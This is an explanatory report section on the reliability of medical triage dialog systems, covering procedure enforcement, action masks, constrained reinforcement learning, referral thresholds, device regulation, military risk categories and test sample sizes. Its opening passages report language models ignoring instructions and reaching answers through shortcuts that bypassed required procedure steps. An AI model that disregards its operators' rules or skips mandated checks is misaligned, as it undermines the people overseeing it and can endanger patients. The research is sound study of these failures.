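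*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a randomized trial in which a language model asked human participants questions to help them reflect. In the first study, the model was instructed to ask one question at a time, but about 40 percent of its turns contained several. The share was about the same in a second study with different instructions. The model also validated participants in roughly a third of its turns, despite an instruction not to, and it drifted further from its instructions as sessions went on. These were minor rules, and a triage service would probably check its important ones more carefully, but the result shows that an instruction may have little effect on a model's behavior.

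Ordinary code can instead keep track of the procedure and give the model only the current step. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, compared this approach with putting the whole procedure in the instructions, using 703 simulated customer-support conversations. A conversation scored 0 if the model skipped, added or misordered any tool call. Otherwise, it scored the share of details, such as an account number, that the model entered correctly. These are the average scores for GPT-4o, an older model:

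| Situation | Procedure in the instructions | Code selects each step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The user lacks required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| All conversations | 0.564 | 0.717 |

Using code to select the steps made no difference when conversations went as planned. It helped when information was missing, because models given the whole procedure often continued anyway. With the code, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 overall, higher than GPT-4o without it. But 0.530 is still a poor score for conversations in which users can't supply a fact, which matters in medical use because many patients don't know which pills they take.

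In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models and 13 business procedures, including patient intake and fraud checks. The models worked through the tasks with tools and did not talk to patients. A model either received the whole procedure at once or worked with a program that released the next step only after the model had reported on the current one.

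| Model | Ran at least half the required tools, whole procedure | Same, one step at a time | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 |

The smallest model's gain in correct answers could be due to chance, but the three losses are statistically significant. Some of the lost answers had come from shortcuts. On a task that required background checks on businesses, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that had bypassed the procedure. Releasing the steps one at a time cut that share to between 0 and 8 percent.

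Running half the required tools is a lenient standard. When Schabert and Peters required every tool, two of the stronger models did worse when working one step at a time, falling from 87 to 84 percent and from 89 to 83 percent. Schabert and Peters could not establish a fair list of required tools for every task, so it is unclear whether this reversal is real.

Models that receive one step at a time also cannot look ahead or work around a mistake in the procedure. Averaged over the four models, giving one step at a time raised the share of answers that were correct and followed the procedure by 13.3 points on patient intake, but lowered it by 21.6 points on a video-classification task with many branches. Triage also has many branches. In the system of Balaji and colleagues, code evaluates the conditions and picks the branch. This may avoid some of the loss, but it requires every relevant fact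 to be in machine-readable form.

Patients also depart from the procedure. Shi and colleagues distinguish users who change their request, users who skip ahead or go back, and users who don't answer the question. The man with the tight chest might interrupt a question about his arm to ask whether he can take his blood-pressure pill. In a strict flowchart, a designer has to draw an arrow for each kind of interruption at each step, so five kinds of interruption and ten steps require 50 extra arrows, plus arrows back. Checking preconditions is more flexible, because the model can answer him and return to the question about his arm as long as it takes no forbidden step in between.

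### Limits on average cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit during training instead of adding rules afterwards. Besides the reward r, each turn has a cost c, such as 1 for sending home a patient who needs emergency care and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over conversations and d is the highest average cost allowed. A common method gives each conversation the score

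reward − λ · cost

and adjusts λ as training goes on. If the average cost is above d, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls.

An ordinary penalty, like the one for under-triage in ResidencyRL, has a fixed weight λ that the designer has to guess. With a constraint, the designer instead states the acceptable rate of under-triage, and training adjusts the penalty to meet it. That makes the requirement easier to write down and discuss with a hospital.

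But the limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still fail badly in individual conversations. Suppose the cost of a conversation ranges from 0 to 10 and the limit is 0.1. A policy meets the limit if every conversation has a cost of 0.1, but also if 99 conversations have a cost of 0 and the hundredth has a cost of 10, since 10 / 100 = 0.1. Both policies count as equally safe under the constraint, although the second may have killed someone.

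A policy can also stay within a limit while failing often in a small group. If 2 percent of patients have an emergency and the limit allows missed emergencies in 1 percent of all conversations, a policy can miss half of the emergencies and still comply. A separate limit for emergency cases would prevent this. However, even if that limit were 1 percent, the policy could still miss one emergency patient in 100, and it could miss the same kind of patient every time.

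Some versions limit the probability that a conversation's total cost exceeds a threshold. If the allowed probability is below 1 percent, a policy that causes one disaster in every 100 conversations breaks the limit, even if the other 99 are harmless. A disaster can still happen in any given conversation. These averages and probabilities are also calculated from training cases, which are usually simulated, and real patients may differ. An action mask does not have this problem, because it blocks the action whenever the record meets the rule's condition.

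### When the record is wrong

A rule can act only on the dialog state, which may differ from the patient's actual condition. Suppose a mask blocks reassurance unless the dialog state lists the patient's breathing as normal. If the system misreads the answers of 2 in every 100 breathless patients and records their breathing as normal, the mask allows reassurance for those two, and the log shows that the system followed the rule.

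Such errors can happen without a bad phone line. TriageMD, which worked with text, confidently misread 1.89 percent of brief replies, compared with 0.35 percent of longer, more descriptive ones. Patients can also give wrong answers. A man who has slowly become used to being out of breath may say his breathing is fine.

A rule that uses probabilities can reduce the danger from uncertain answers. On the bad phone line in the first section, the system began with a probability of 0.3 that the man's pain spread to his arm. If the recognizer reports "no" this time, the same calculation lowers the probability to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05. A rule that permits reassurance only below 0.01 would make the system ask again, and a second "no" would lower the probability to about 0.007.

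That calculation assumes the two recognition errors are independent. If the recognizer has trouble with the man's accent, it may make the same mistake twice. Asking a differently worded question, or having him type the answer, would be a better check than repetition.

Developers of speech systems have also tried to teach policies when to ask for clarification. Fazel-Zarandi, Casale and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Dialog Policies in Noisy Environments*, trained policies for an Amazon service that answered questions about movies. Their simulated user spoke through a speech synthesizer, and they added noise until the recognizer got as many words wrong as it did with real customers. The policy could answer, confirm what it had heard or ask for missing information. It earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 12 for a wrong one and 3 or 6 for a clarifying question.

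A system using fixed rules based on the recognizer's confidence scores gave wrong answers 6.2 percent of the time. Two learned policies did so 7.2 and 5.0 percent of the time, and these differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the results. The learned policies asked fewer clarifying questions, so they mainly saved users time. That may suit movie questions, but a triage service would rather ask more questions and make fewer errors.

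A follow-up, *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019), found that simulated errors differed from real ones. Missing words made up 33 percent of the recognizer's errors with real customers, but 58 percent when noise was added to synthetic speech. The researchers also simulated errors by replacing words in the text with ones the recognizer had confused them with in the past, which gave a more realistic mixture of errors.

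Two policies, one trained with noisy audio and the other with replaced words, were then tested in 2,400 simulated dialogs using recordings of what the recognizer had produced for real customers. The policy trained with noisy audio caught 41 percent of the misheard turns. The one trained with replaced words caught 51 percent but asked more clarifying questions. In a study with 16 people, ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Speech recognition has changed so much since then that these rates don't apply to current systems, but a policy trained on one kind of error may still miss another.

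### Adding a requirement after launch

Users often do things the designers did not expect, and a hospital may change its procedures. Adapting a learned policy to even a small change can take a lot of work. In *A Teacher-Student Framework for Maintainable Dialog Manager*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied a system that recommended restaurants in Beijing. They had trained it on about 2,400 simulated dialogs in which users could ask where a restaurant was but could not ask for confirmation, as in "Is this restaurant located in Zhongguancun?"

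In tests with simulated users who asked for confirmation, the system's success rate fell from 96.2 to 90.1 percent, and only 57 percent of its responses to those requests were reasonable. Supporting these requests changed the network's inputs, so the old weights no longer fitted. Retraining from scratch required a new user simulator and about 2,600 more dialogs.

Wang and colleagues avoided this by writing four rules, each requiring the system to state one detail that a user might want to confirm. They then trained a new network on the old conversation logs to copy the rules where they applied and the old policy everywhere else. The new network needed no new conversations and performed almost as well as the retrained system.

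This is imitation learning with a rule as the expert, so the rule affects only the network's training, and the finished system can still break it. A mask containing the same rule would prevent the system from breaking it, but would only work if the system already had a suitable action and could recognize the request.

A handwritten procedure is easier to correct. In pilot runs by Schabert and Peters, releasing steps one at a time lowered accuracy on a customer-service task by 14 points. The log of each step showed that this happened because the procedure checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it had already been resolved. Another language model reordered the two checks in under a minute, and the loss shrank to 4 points. If the researchers had seen only the final answers, they would have had to search hundreds of conversations for the cause.

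Even a one-line rule needs some retesting when a learned policy makes the remaining decisions. Suppose a hospital adds a mask that forbids advice until the system has asked about blood thinners. The rule takes effect immediately, but the conversations it changes now include a question and an answer that the policy may rarely have encountered at that point in a conversation. As with copied conversations, the policy may behave worse in unfamiliar states. The hospital can limit the most intensive retesting to conversations in which the mask blocks an action, since the others run exactly as before.

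A sentence added to a language model's instructions can affect every reply, so it leaves no such set of unchanged conversations.

### Cases that nobody wrote a rule for

Rules are most useful for rare emergencies, where learning is weakest. A doctor who knows that chest tightness with breathlessness is dangerous can write a rule for it without collecting any examples. Reinforcement learning may teach the policy to ask fewer questions, but it can't remove the rule.

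But rules are poor at choosing among many reasonable actions. Williams, Asadi and Zweig compared their network with rules that Microsoft customer-support professionals had written and real customers used. The rules got every step right in 64.9 percent of test dialogs about forgotten passwords and 42.1 percent of those about inaccessible accounts. After training on about 30 corrected dialogs, the network without any mask did better than the rules, even though the researchers had settled doubtful cases in the rules' favor.

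A learned policy can also show what the rules lack. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the learned policy often asked which area the user wanted when the rules would already have offered a restaurant. The researchers added this question to the rules, which raised the rules' success rate from 69.5 to 74.9 percent. A further change raised it to 75.3 percent, close to the 76.7 percent of the learned policy they had studied. For this small task, training a policy and then writing the useful behavior into rules gave nearly the same performance in a form that people could read. It is unclear whether this would work for medicine, where far more situations are possible.

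The main danger of relying on rules is that they can miss patients like the woman in the first section, who reports nausea and an aching jaw. A mask that applies to chest pain would not cover her. Staff could extend it to everyone with nausea or jaw pain, but most of those people have a stomach bug or a bad tooth, and sending them all to emergency care would overwhelm the hospital. A learned policy might recognize the combination from similar patients in its training data, or it might mistakenly send her to a dentist.

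A sensible design would therefore mask the few actions known in advance to be dangerous and let the learned policy choose among the rest. It would also pass a conversation to a clinician when the policy is uncertain or no procedure fits. Some services also have physicians watch live chats, which a later section examines. Without a physician watching, the woman's safety depends on the system detecting that her case is unusual. If the policy is confident that she needs a dentist, no rule applies and the system does not call a clinician.

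## How much error medical and military uses can tolerate

A service that passes doubtful cases to a clinician needs a threshold for how much doubt triggers a referral. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, how common emergencies are, and whether anyone would catch a mistake in time.

### When to refer

Suppose the man with the tight chest has an emergency with probability p. Referring him when he is well has a cost, C_false, which covers the ambulance, the hospital bed and his lost day. Telling him to stay at home when he is having a heart attack has a much larger cost, C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing extra, the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_false for referring him and p · C_miss for not referring him. Referral is the better choice when

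p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for referral is p = 1/51, or about 2 percent, where p is the probability that the patient needs it. At p = 5 percent, the expected harm of keeping him at home equals 2.5 false alarms, and that of referring him equals 0.95. At p = 1 percent, the figures are 0.5 and 0.99, so he can stay at home.

For patients right at this threshold, about 49 of every 50 referrals are false alarms, so a high rate of over-triage does not by itself show that a policy is bad. The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of p. If a policy estimates the risk at 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent, it will keep a patient at home who should be referred, even though it applies the rule correctly. A language model that only writes the next message does not output p, so designers have to estimate it separately.

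The threshold rises if someone can catch mistakes. Suppose a nurse phones every patient within the hour and catches 80 percent of the missed emergencies in time. The expected harm from a miss then falls from that of 50 false alarms to that of 10, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9 percent. This only works if the nurse notices what the policy overlooked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has warned that clinicians rely too heavily on software recommendations, especially when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

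If the emergency department is so full that each false alarm delays someone else's care and does ten times as much harm as before, the threshold rises to 10/60, or 17 percent.

### From one decision to a whole conversation

If a conversation contains n decisions, each is wrong with probability ε, the errors are independent and any error spoils the conversation, then its reliability is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a conversation with 20 decisions that are each 99 percent accurate has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, chance of containing no errors. Raising that chance to 99 percent requires an error rate of about 0.05 percent per decision, or one in 2,000.

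| Accuracy per decision | 10 decisions | 20 decisions | 40 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 12.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 66.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Errors in real conversations are seldom independent. If the average error rate is 1 percent per decision and each conversation has 20 decisions, the share of conversations with at least one error can range from 1 percent, if all the errors fall in the same conversations, to 20 percent, if no conversation has more than one. The table is therefore too pessimistic when errors cluster in the same conversations.

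Correlated errors are more dangerous because they defeat double-checking. Two independent checkers that each miss 5 percent of emergencies will both miss only 0.25 percent, but a second checker that misses the same patients as the first adds nothing. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 rate the urgency of the same 50 written cases ten times. It was right about 66 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, the chance of it getting a given case wrong all ten times would be about 1 in 46,000. It did so in 12 of the 50 cases, and asking it again would not have helped with those.

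A policy can also correct many errors later in the conversation. Suppose 19 of the 20 decisions are questions, the policy asks the wrong one 1 percent of the time, and it recovers from 95 percent of these mistakes. The last decision, whether to refer, is also wrong 1 percent of the time, but the policy has no later chance to correct it. The conversation then succeeds about 98 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without recovery, and the final decision causes about half of the remaining failures. Designers with limited resources for checking should probably devote much of them to that decision.

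### What clinicians accept

Trauma surgeons have published the best-known limits. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sets a goal for under-triage, which means taking a severely injured patient to a hospital that is not a trauma center. This should happen to fewer than 5 percent of severely injured patients. If a region counts only patients who then died of potentially preventable causes, the target is 1 percent or less. The acceptable rate of over-triage, the share of patients taken to a trauma center who did not need one, is 25 to 35 percent. The 2022 edition, as revised in July 2025, requires trauma centers to audit both rates, but its audit list gives no number for either.

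These limits do not transfer easily to a chatbot, because severe cases are rarer among people who write to a triage service. Suppose 10,000 people report chest pain, 200 of them have an emergency, and a policy refers 3,000 people, including 190 of the 200. It misses 10 of the 200 emergencies, so its under-triage is 5 percent. Of the 3,000 people it refers, 2,810 have no emergency, so its over-triage by the surgeons' definition is 94 percent. To reduce that to 35 percent while catching the same 190 emergencies, the policy could refer only about 292 people, so it would have to clear 99 percent of the people without an emergency.

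Emergency physicians instead measure misses as the share of patients sent home who have a major cardiac event (death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen an artery) within about a month. In the example above, that would be 10 out of 7,000, or 0.14 percent. A vendor could therefore correctly report the same policy's miss rate as either 5 percent or 0.14 percent.

The American College of Emergency Physicians accepted a miss rate of 1 to 2 percent in a 2018 policy. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked 126 people at an emergency-medicine conference what risk they would be comfortable with when discharging a patient. Only 31 percent chose 1 to 2 percent, and half chose 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Under the referral formula, a threshold of 2 percent means that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, 0.1 percent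 means 999 times, and 0.01 percent means 9,999 times.

The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers from an online audience of more than 2,000. The stricter answers are hard to meet even in a hospital. Samuels and colleagues cite studies in which patients whom doctors had scored as low-risk, with the help of heart tracings and blood tests, still had a 0.4 to 1.7 percent risk of a cardiac event. A chatbot has neither test, so it would probably have to refer nearly everyone with chest pain if a hospital held it to 0.1 percent.

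Such caution harms patients too. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), physicians reported that they would not have admitted 29 percent of their chest-pain patients if a miss rate of 1 to 2 percent had been acceptable. A hospital stay carries risks, and Samuels and colleagues cite a US government estimate that 4 percent of inpatients catch at least one infection in the hospital.

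### What clinicians achieve

Human triage errors often far exceed the published limits. The 5 percent limit on under-triage is a goal, and it would be misleading for a developer to present it as normal human performance. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, examined 37,174 severely injured adults in Ontario between 2009 and 2020, and 63.5 percent of them first went to a hospital that was not a trauma center. Distance may explain some of this. Of the patients who did go straight to a trauma center, 52.9 percent had only minor injuries, so the province missed both targets. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* concludes that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets either the 5 percent limit or a looser Dutch limit of 10 percent while keeping over-triage acceptable.

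Telephone helplines are a closer comparison for a chatbot. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) matched hospital records with 98,946 calls to England's NHS 111 line. A call handler without medical training first assessed each patient using a computer program, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, assessed the patient again.

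The researchers counted a call as a potential under-triage if the clinician judged that the patient could wait more than six hours, but within a day a hospital admitted the patient or an emergency department rated the case as very urgent. This happened in 1.7 percent of calls. But the clinicians had given a low rating to 16.4 percent of the 3,003 patients whom an emergency department rated as very urgent or needing immediate resuscitation. As with learned policies, the average over all callers greatly understates the risk for the most urgent cases. Some of these patients may have got worse after the call, so not every low rating was necessarily a mistake.

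The call handlers had given a similarly low rating to only 159 of the 3,003, or 5.3 percent. This figure makes them look better than they were, because most callers they told to look after themselves never reached the second stage and so were not in the data. The handlers were also much more cautious, in effect using a lower threshold for referral. Of the callers they wanted seen within two hours, 20.8 percent went to an emergency department, compared with 46.0 percent of those the clinicians wanted seen that soon.

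The number of calls also matters. NHS 111 handles more than 50,000 calls a day and passes about half of them on for a second assessment. If 1.7 percent of the calls passed on were under-triaged, about 425 patients a day would be affected. A rural clinic with 20 calls a day and the same error rate would under-triage about one patient every three days.

Other helplines report lower rates, but they measure them differently. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* gives an under-triage rate of 4.9 percent, and an over-triage rate of 39.6 percent among callers sent to an emergency department. In *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage*, hospital specialists judged that a helpline had potentially under-triaged 8.1 percent of 556 visits by children. An expert panel's review of the disputed cases lowered the figure to 3.8 percent.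 Because human rates vary so widely, a developer can make a chatbot look better by choosing a higher one for comparison.

### How medical-device rules grade conversational software

Neither the US nor the EU sets a maximum error rate for conversational software. Both grade a product by what its maker intends it to do and how much harm a wrong output could cause, and ask for stronger evidence for products with higher grades.

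US law exempts decision-support software from medical-device rules only if it is for health professionals who can review the basis of its recommendations themselves, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device, according to the CITI Program, as does software for time-critical decisions, according to JD Supra. A chatbot offered to patients for assessing chest pain would therefore fall under the rules on both grounds. Devices fall into class I, II or III, with the strictest requirements for class III.

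On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes grading them on two axes, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. The paper raises the question of how to weigh under-triage against over-triage but does not settle on a ratio like the 50 to 1 above.

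For chatbots, the FDA is considering the risk of a whole conversation, since one that begins with general information can end by telling the patient what to do. It also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such advice less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Another idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would bring useful tools to patients sooner, but monitoring may reveal a fault in handling rare emergencies only after it has harmed someone.

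None of this is binding yet. The comment period closed on October 19, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported hundreds of responses. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's existing risk-based approach applies until it issues formal guidance.

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule puts chest-pain triage in class III. But EU guidance classifies triage as directing a patient's care instead of diagnosing, which usually leads to class IIb even for life-threatening conditions. From class IIa upward,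 an independent body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. The European Commission proposed a revision in December 2025 that would put some software in lower classes. The EU's AI Act adds further duties for AI in devices in class IIa or above, starting no earlier than August 2027.

Both systems depend on intended use, so the device rules may not cover a general-purpose chatbot if the company selling it doesn't present it as a medical product, even though many people ask it about chest pain.

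### Military risk categories

The US military's general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, grades each hazard by severity and probability. Severity has four levels. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone or cause permanent total disability, a critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in the hospital, a marginal one could cost someone a day of work, and a negligible one would do less. Damage to equipment and the environment counts as well. The standard combines the two ratings in a matrix:

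| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

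The percentages are examples from the standard's appendix. Under Pentagon policy, a program can accept even a high risk, but only with the approval of the military service's top acquisition official. The matrix therefore determines who must take responsibility for a risk, but it does not set a limit on acceptable error.

Measuring probability "over the system's life" matters a great deal for a conversational system. Suppose a medical chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving fatal advice in any one conversation. For a single conversation, the probability would be rated remote and the risk serious. Over 10,000 conversations, the chance of at least one death is about 63 percent, so the probability would be rated frequent and the risk high.

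The standard also states that engineers can seldom estimate the probability that a software function will fail. For software, it therefore replaces probability with a control category, which depends on how much the software controls and whether a person can intervene. The examples below do not come from the standard.

| Control category | Conversational example | Required work if an error could kill |
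|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Sets a drug pump, and nobody can intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Tells a medic to act at once, and a wrong or late message allows the harm | Same as category 1 |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | Proposes a treatment that several independent checks must confirm | Same, without the code analysis |
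| 4. Influential | Summarizes a casualty report that an officer weighs with other information | Requirements and architecture analysis, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Books routine appointments | None |

This approach fits learned policies poorly, because engineers could use it to analyze the code of an action mask but not the trained model that the mask restricts. Most of the evidence then has to come from testing.

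A better-known US policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no error rate and gives no fixed definition of "appropriate". It covers weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that advises medics or records casualty reports. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and can change it without a new law, but must notify the defense committees in Congress.

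### A clinic and a patrol

The same chatbot could advise a clinic with a physician nearby and a patrol with no radio contact. Suppose that a missed emergency again does as much harm as 50 ordinary false alarms, and that the physician catches 80 percent of misses in time. In the clinic, a miss then does as much harm on average as 10 false alarms, so the chatbot should raise an alarm when the probability of an emergency is above 9 percent.

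Nobody catches a missed emergency on the patrol, so each one does the full harm of 50. False alarms are more harmful too, because carrying a soldier out of hiding or turning back may put everyone in danger. If the harm of a false alarm is 10, the threshold is 10/60, or 17 percent. The patrol should therefore evacuate somewhat less readily than the clinic refers, although each of its mistakes does five to ten times as much harm. Adjusting the threshold can't make up for that, so the patrol needs a policy that better distinguishes emergencies from other cases.

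Each treatment also has its own threshold. A soldier can lose a limb if a tourniquet is left on for many hours, but severe bleeding can kill within minutes. The policy should therefore recommend a tourniquet at a fairly low probability of severe bleeding, even if its threshold for recommending evacuation is high.

In the clinic, a chatbot that is unsure can also stop and call the physician, which it can't do on the patrol. A system that handles 90 percent of cases well and hands over the other 10 percent could therefore work well in a clinic. On the patrol, patients in the other 10 percent would have only their comrades' training to rely on. The same concern applies to a field-care chatbot, described in a later section, that is meant as a "90% solution".

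Mass casualties also change how much over-triage is tolerable, even with good communications. The American College of Surgeons generally worries more about under-triage, but its 2014 edition notes that over-triage can reduce survival in a disaster. If 40 wounded people arrive at a field hospital with two operating tables, every unnecessary operation delays someone who needs one. A fixed triage threshold that works when there are few patients could therefore lead to more deaths when there are many.

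### What to compare a system with

People who agree on the error rates can still disagree about whether a system is good enough, because they compare it with different things.

Some compare a medical dialog policy with a system that never misses an emergency. One argument for this standard is that a program can repeat the same error with every similar patient, in every hospital that uses it. Another is that nobody can hold a program responsible the way a medical board holds a doctor responsible. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that US states are willing to let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable. But no human service catches every emergency, and the unnecessary chest-pain admissions show that trying to do so also harms patients.

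Others compare the system with a human professional. The FDA's discussion paper considers evaluating devices much as hospitals evaluate and credential physicians. Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

This comparison also requires choosing a human and a task. Five expert nurses chose the right level of care in 94.4 percent of the 50 written cases that Janiszewski and colleagues used, but written cases contain the needed facts, which real callers often leave out. Sexton and colleagues measured potential under-triage by later hospital admission and found that its odds differed about 16-fold across the middle 95 percent of clinicians, so a chatbot could match the average clinician and still be much worse than a good one.

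A model and a group of nurses with the same average error rate can also pose different risks. If one nurse misjudges a patient's symptoms, the patient may call again and reach a nurse who judges them correctly. A model may repeat its mistake on every call, for example by missing a possible heart attack in a woman with nausea and an aching jaw.

The third comparison is with no help at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), argued that badly calibrated rules could delay access to beneficial tools, which it expects to expand care in underserved communities. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, but its point holds for anyone who can't reach a clinician, because rejecting an imperfect system does not give them a better one.

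Whether a chatbot's error rate is acceptable can depend on what people would use instead, because the same chatbot can be better than no advice and worse than a nurse line. Suppose 100 people are having heart attacks, and 60 of them would go to a hospital without any advice. If a chatbot gives the right advice to 80 of them and everyone follows it, 80 go. If they had instead phoned a nurse line that under-triaged 16 percent of them, like the clinicians in the English study, 84 would have gone.

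The gain of 20 is also net of some losses. If the chatbot errs equally often with patients who would have gone without it and those who would have stayed at home, it persuades 32 of the 40 who would have stayed at home to go. It also persuades 12 of the 60 who would have gone to stay at home, which leaves them worse off. That trade is acceptable if only total survivors count, but it may not be if a medical service must not make its own patients worse off.

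The fairest comparison is probably with what each person would have done without the system. Most people with a working phone would have turned to a human helpline or a doctor, so a chatbot that replaces the helpline should at least match it, including in emergencies. Soldiers on patrol without a radio would have relied on their own training.

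## How many conversations it takes to show reliability

Suppose a hospital decides that a triage policy may fail in at most 1 percent of conversations. The developer runs 100 test conversations and finds no failures. But a policy that fails in 2 percent of conversations would have about a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 without a failure, so 100 conversations are too few to rule out a 2 percent failure rate.

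### The zero-failure bound

If a policy fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

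p ≈ 3 / n

If a policy completes n conversations without a failure, and n is above 30, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This means that a policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95 percent of tests of n conversations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far.

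The table shows roughly how many conversations a test needs, depending on how many failures it allows.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose a column before they start. If they plan for 300 conversations and extend the test whenever they see a failure, a bad policy gets several chances to pass.

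A good policy can also fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the hospital's limit, the policy has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 conversations without a failure. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. A developer whose policy is only slightly better than the limit therefore needs a much longer test that allows some failures.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. After 300 conversations without a failure, the highest plausible rate is 1 percent, and the true rate is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. For example, a clinic that treats the policy's failure rate as 1 percent might reject it in favor of a phone line known to fail 0.8 percent of the time, even though the policy may well be safer.

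### Emergencies need a sample of their own

If 2 percent of patients have an emergency, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen patients includes about 60 emergencies. If the system handles all 3,000 without failure, the test shows that the overall failure rate is below 0.1 percent, but only that the failure rate in emergencies is below about 5 percent. To show that the emergency failure rate is below 1 percent, the developer needs 300 emergencies, which means testing about 15,000 random patients or selecting 300 emergency cases.

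Collecting them takes much less work, but the same problem recurs on a smaller scale. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the emergency patients resembles the woman with nausea and an aching jaw. The 300 cases then include about 15 like her, and 15 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 percent. Murphy and Saenz's diagnostics test is an extreme example. It included two high-risk cases, and a policy that handled both perfectly could still fail with up to 78 percent of such patients.

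Every important group therefore needs about 300 cases for a 1 percent limit, and testers can only sample the groups they have thought of.

### Repeated runs, simulated users and graders

Running the same case many times is easier than writing new cases, but it adds less information. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 language models on 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or reporting a car accident to an insurer. A language model played the customer, and each model attempted each task 20 times. They give the variance of the average success rate as

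(τ² + average of θ(1 − θ)/N) / M

where θ is the success rate on one task, τ² is how much θ varies between tasks, N is the number of runs per task and M is the number of tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of runs, with a standard error of 1.9 points. By this formula, a single run per task would have given a standard error of about 2.1 points, so 19 extra runs per task made the estimate only slightly more precise. Repetition is useful for a different purpose, which is finding out whether a model fails at the same tasks every time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise separates variation in an agent's behavior from uncertainty in the benchmark's estimate.

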